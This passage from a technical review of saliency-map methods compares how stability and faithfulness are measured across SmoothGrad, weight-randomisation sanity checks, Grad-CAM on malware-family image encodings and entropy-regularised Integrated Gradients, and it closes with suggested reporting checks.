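Yeh and colleagues conclude that stability and faithfulness need not conflict. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find a trade-off, but they define both terms differently. They use "stability" to mean robustness to changes in the training data, not to noise in the image, and "fidelity" to mean how close the smoothed map is to the same network's unsmoothed map.

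They prove that SmoothGrad's fidelity error is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. This limit grows in proportion to σ. The stability error is the largest expected effect of replacing one training example. Ye and Farnia describe its bound as improving by a factor of 1/σ, but in the theorem the factor is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)}$$

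where β limits how sharply the training loss curves and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The factor is close to 1/σ only if βc is close to zero. With βc = 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% instead of half.

Both results are upper limits, so they don't prove that a trade-off occurs in any particular network. In a linear classifier, for example, smoothing doesn't change the map, so the fidelity error is zero at every σ. Ye and Farnia show the trade-off more directly in experiments. They couldn't retrain a network for each changed example, so they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. As σ rose, the distance between the two networks' maps fell, while the distance between each smoothed map and its unsmoothed version grew.

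Euclidean distance also falls if averaging merely shrinks the map's values. SSIM and the Jaccard index for the top 500 pixels mostly avoid this problem. The smoothing noise in the table is 15% of the pixel range.

| Map method | SSIM between networks: plain, smoothed | Top-500 Jaccard: plain, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270, 0.326 | 0.085, 0.163 |
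| Grad-CAM | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.110, 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874, 0.886 | 0.127, 0.221 |

Smoothing doubled the Jaccard index for the input gradient, but the two networks still shared only about 22% of their top 500 pixels.

A larger fidelity error doesn't necessarily mean a less faithful map. In the toy example, SmoothGrad predicts the effect of large changes better because it is far from the plain gradient. The two papers are compatible because smoothing moves the map away from the network's response to tiny changes and may bring it closer to the response to large ones.

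### Stability without information

A constant map is perfectly stable, and some real methods also produce stable maps that depend little on what the network has learned.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights layer by layer, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even with every layer randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Both kinds of guided map looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Yet guided backpropagation maps change less under noise than gradient maps do.

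In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that nothing in an image predicted its label. The guided backpropagation maps changed, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and could have passed for sensible explanations.

The result for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. When measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, probably because smooth maps get high SSIM scores even by chance. A paper that reports passing a randomisation test should therefore state which measure it used.

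Stability scores can stay almost the same when a network loses everything it has learned. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomised an Inception network in the same way and described max-sensitivity as almost unchanged for the methods they tested. For Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by pixel differences, it was 0.26 for the trained network, peaked at 0.41 and ended at 0.30 with all weights random, so the fully randomised network's maps were nearly as stable as the trained network's. These figures are averages over only ten images, with five noisy copies of each.

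Infidelity rose from 0.0001 to about 3,500 over the same test, but this may not mean that it detects the damage. Randomising only the final layer reduced infidelity to 0.000002, although this alone would ruin the predictions. Infidelity is a squared error in the class score, so multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies infidelity by 100. It also compares the map with whatever function the network computes, so a map can be perfectly faithful to a random network.

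### Malware images

*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (Bhavikatti and Stamp, August 2026) provides evidence that stability and faithfulness can diverge. Bhavikatti and Stamp turned malicious programs into images in eight ways and trained a separate MobileNetV2 on each kind of image to recognise 17 malware families. For example, "Grayscale" uses each byte of the program as a pixel's brightness, "Byteclass" colours each byte by type, and "Bigram Polar" plots how often pairs of consecutive bytes occur.

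They computed Grad-CAM maps for all eight. To measure faithfulness, they averaged the probability of the correct family as they revealed pixels from most to least salient, then subtracted the average as they masked pixels in the same order. To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise to the input images at σ = 5 on the 0–255 scale (about 0.02 on the 0–1 scale) and computed the Spearman correlation between the maps for the clean and noisy images.

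| Encoding | Accuracy | Faithfulness (rank) | Map correlation (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram Polar | 0.609 | 0.229 (1) | 0.687 (7) |
| Entropy Hilbert | 0.688 | 0.121 (2) | 0.818 (6) |
| Byteclass | 0.536 | 0.118 (3) | 0.944 (1) |
| Bigram Cartesian | 0.601 | 0.106 (4) | 0.835 (5) |
| HIT | 0.532 | 0.095 (5) | 0.889 (4) |
| Spiral | 0.489 | 0.081 (6) | 0.547 (8) |
| Grayscale | 0.592 | 0.056 (7) | 0.934 (2) |
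| Byteclass Hilbert | 0.433 | 0.053 (8) | 0.917 (3) |

Bhavikatti and Stamp call the stability ranking nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking, and see a fundamental tension between the two qualities. The table supports a weaker claim, because the correlation between the rankings is −0.33, and two unrelated rankings of eight items would often have a correlation that far from zero. Bhavikatti and Stamp also describe Byteclass as weak on faithfulness, although it ranks third on that measure and first on stability.

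Each row also has its own network and its own kind of image, so the differences don't come from the map method. The maps explain the correct family, which the networks often failed to predict. When a network gives this family a low probability, that limits how high the faithfulness score can be. The results still show that a user who chose an encoding by map stability could end up with one of the least faithful, such as Grayscale.

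### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* claims a large gain in stability without a loss of faithfulness. Its method follows the path from the baseline to the image, as Integrated Gradients does, but divides each small change in the score among the pixels by a different rule:

$$M_i(x)=\int\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\,dS$$

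Here $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. Pixels with larger gradients get larger shares, and the temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. As τ grows, the map approaches a uniform one.

The paper reports that stability on ImageNet improved about 55-fold on average over the next-best method. Most of this improvement comes from scores that depend on the size of the map's values. Max-sensitivity, computed here without rescaling the maps, improved 31-fold to 200-fold across six networks. Relative input stability, which divides the change in the map by the map's length, improved 1.4-fold to 13-fold.

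Spreading the saliency evenly automatically lowers the first score, because a map with small values can't change much in absolute terms. If a total of 1 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, the map has a Euclidean length of 0.0026, compared with 0.1 if the same total is spread evenly over 100 values.

Dividing by the map's length removes this effect, but not the influence of a uniform background. Suppose a map has a value of 1 everywhere plus a pattern of typical size 0.01. If noise replaced the pattern with an unrelated one, the map would change by only about 1.4% of its length. Subtracting each map's mean before comparing them would show whether the pattern is stable.

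The new maps aren't uniform, since they matched object outlines better than the other methods' maps did. On ResNet101, their average overlap with the object (intersection over union) was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for SmoothGrad and 0.08 for Integrated Gradients. This is evidence about which regions the maps highlight, though a network may also rely on the background.

On the three faithfulness tests, which add or remove pixels in order of saliency, the method led the best alternatives by an average of 0.44%, which the paper calls comparable. The evidence therefore supports greater stability at about the same faithfulness. The choice of τ also involves a trade-off, since faithfulness and localisation peaked at about τ = 3, while a measure of noise in the maps kept improving as τ rose further.

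SmoothGrad had the lowest score on the insertion test for all six networks. It was 5 to 17 times more stable than Integrated Gradients when measured by max-sensitivity, but less stable on two of the six networks when measured by relative input stability. The comparison didn't include the plain gradient, so it can't show how much of the poor insertion result is due to smoothing.

### Which map suits which use

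A map should arguably change when the network's local behaviour changes. If a faint alteration makes the network sensitive to different pixels, a map that stays the same does not show this. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach, saying that a map that measures the network's sensitivity may have to be volatile, and that making it less volatile could push it towards a constant map.

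The opposing argument is based on how people use saliency maps. Two photographs of the same skin lesion have different sensor noise, and a doctor can't use an explanation that applies to only one of them. If the model's score hardly differs between the photographs, the fluctuations that differ between their gradient maps had little effect on the decision.

The disagreement is mostly about how large an input change a map should describe. The gradient describes tiny changes, which matter to someone looking for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. SmoothGrad describes average behaviour over a neighbourhood. For images from a noisy camera, a sensible σ is the camera's noise level, because the blurred score is then the average score over repeated photographs of the same scene.

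Ye and Farnia similarly distinguish two uses of saliency maps. To explain why a network misclassified an image, a map must be faithful to that network. Maps used to learn about the world, such as which parts of a retinal photograph are related to anaemia, must not depend on the particular training sample. Smoothing a single network's map isn't enough for this second use, and researchers should also compare several independently trained networks.

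Anyone who reports a stability score should report some checks with it:

- **Weight randomisation:** the similarity between maps from the trained and the randomised network, with the same measure and treatment of signs as in the noise test. If it is about as high as the similarity between clean and noisy maps, the stability says little about what the network has learned.
- **Faithfulness:** a test on the same images and network, with changes of the size that matter for the intended use. For a noisy camera, removing large squares would be a poor choice.
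- **Map scale and background:** the stability score after scaling each map to length one, and again after subtracting its mean.
- **Smoothing settings:** σ, the number of samples, the similarity between two runs on the clean image, and the distance from the unsmoothed map. Without these, readers can't separate the stability of the explanation from the effect of averaging.
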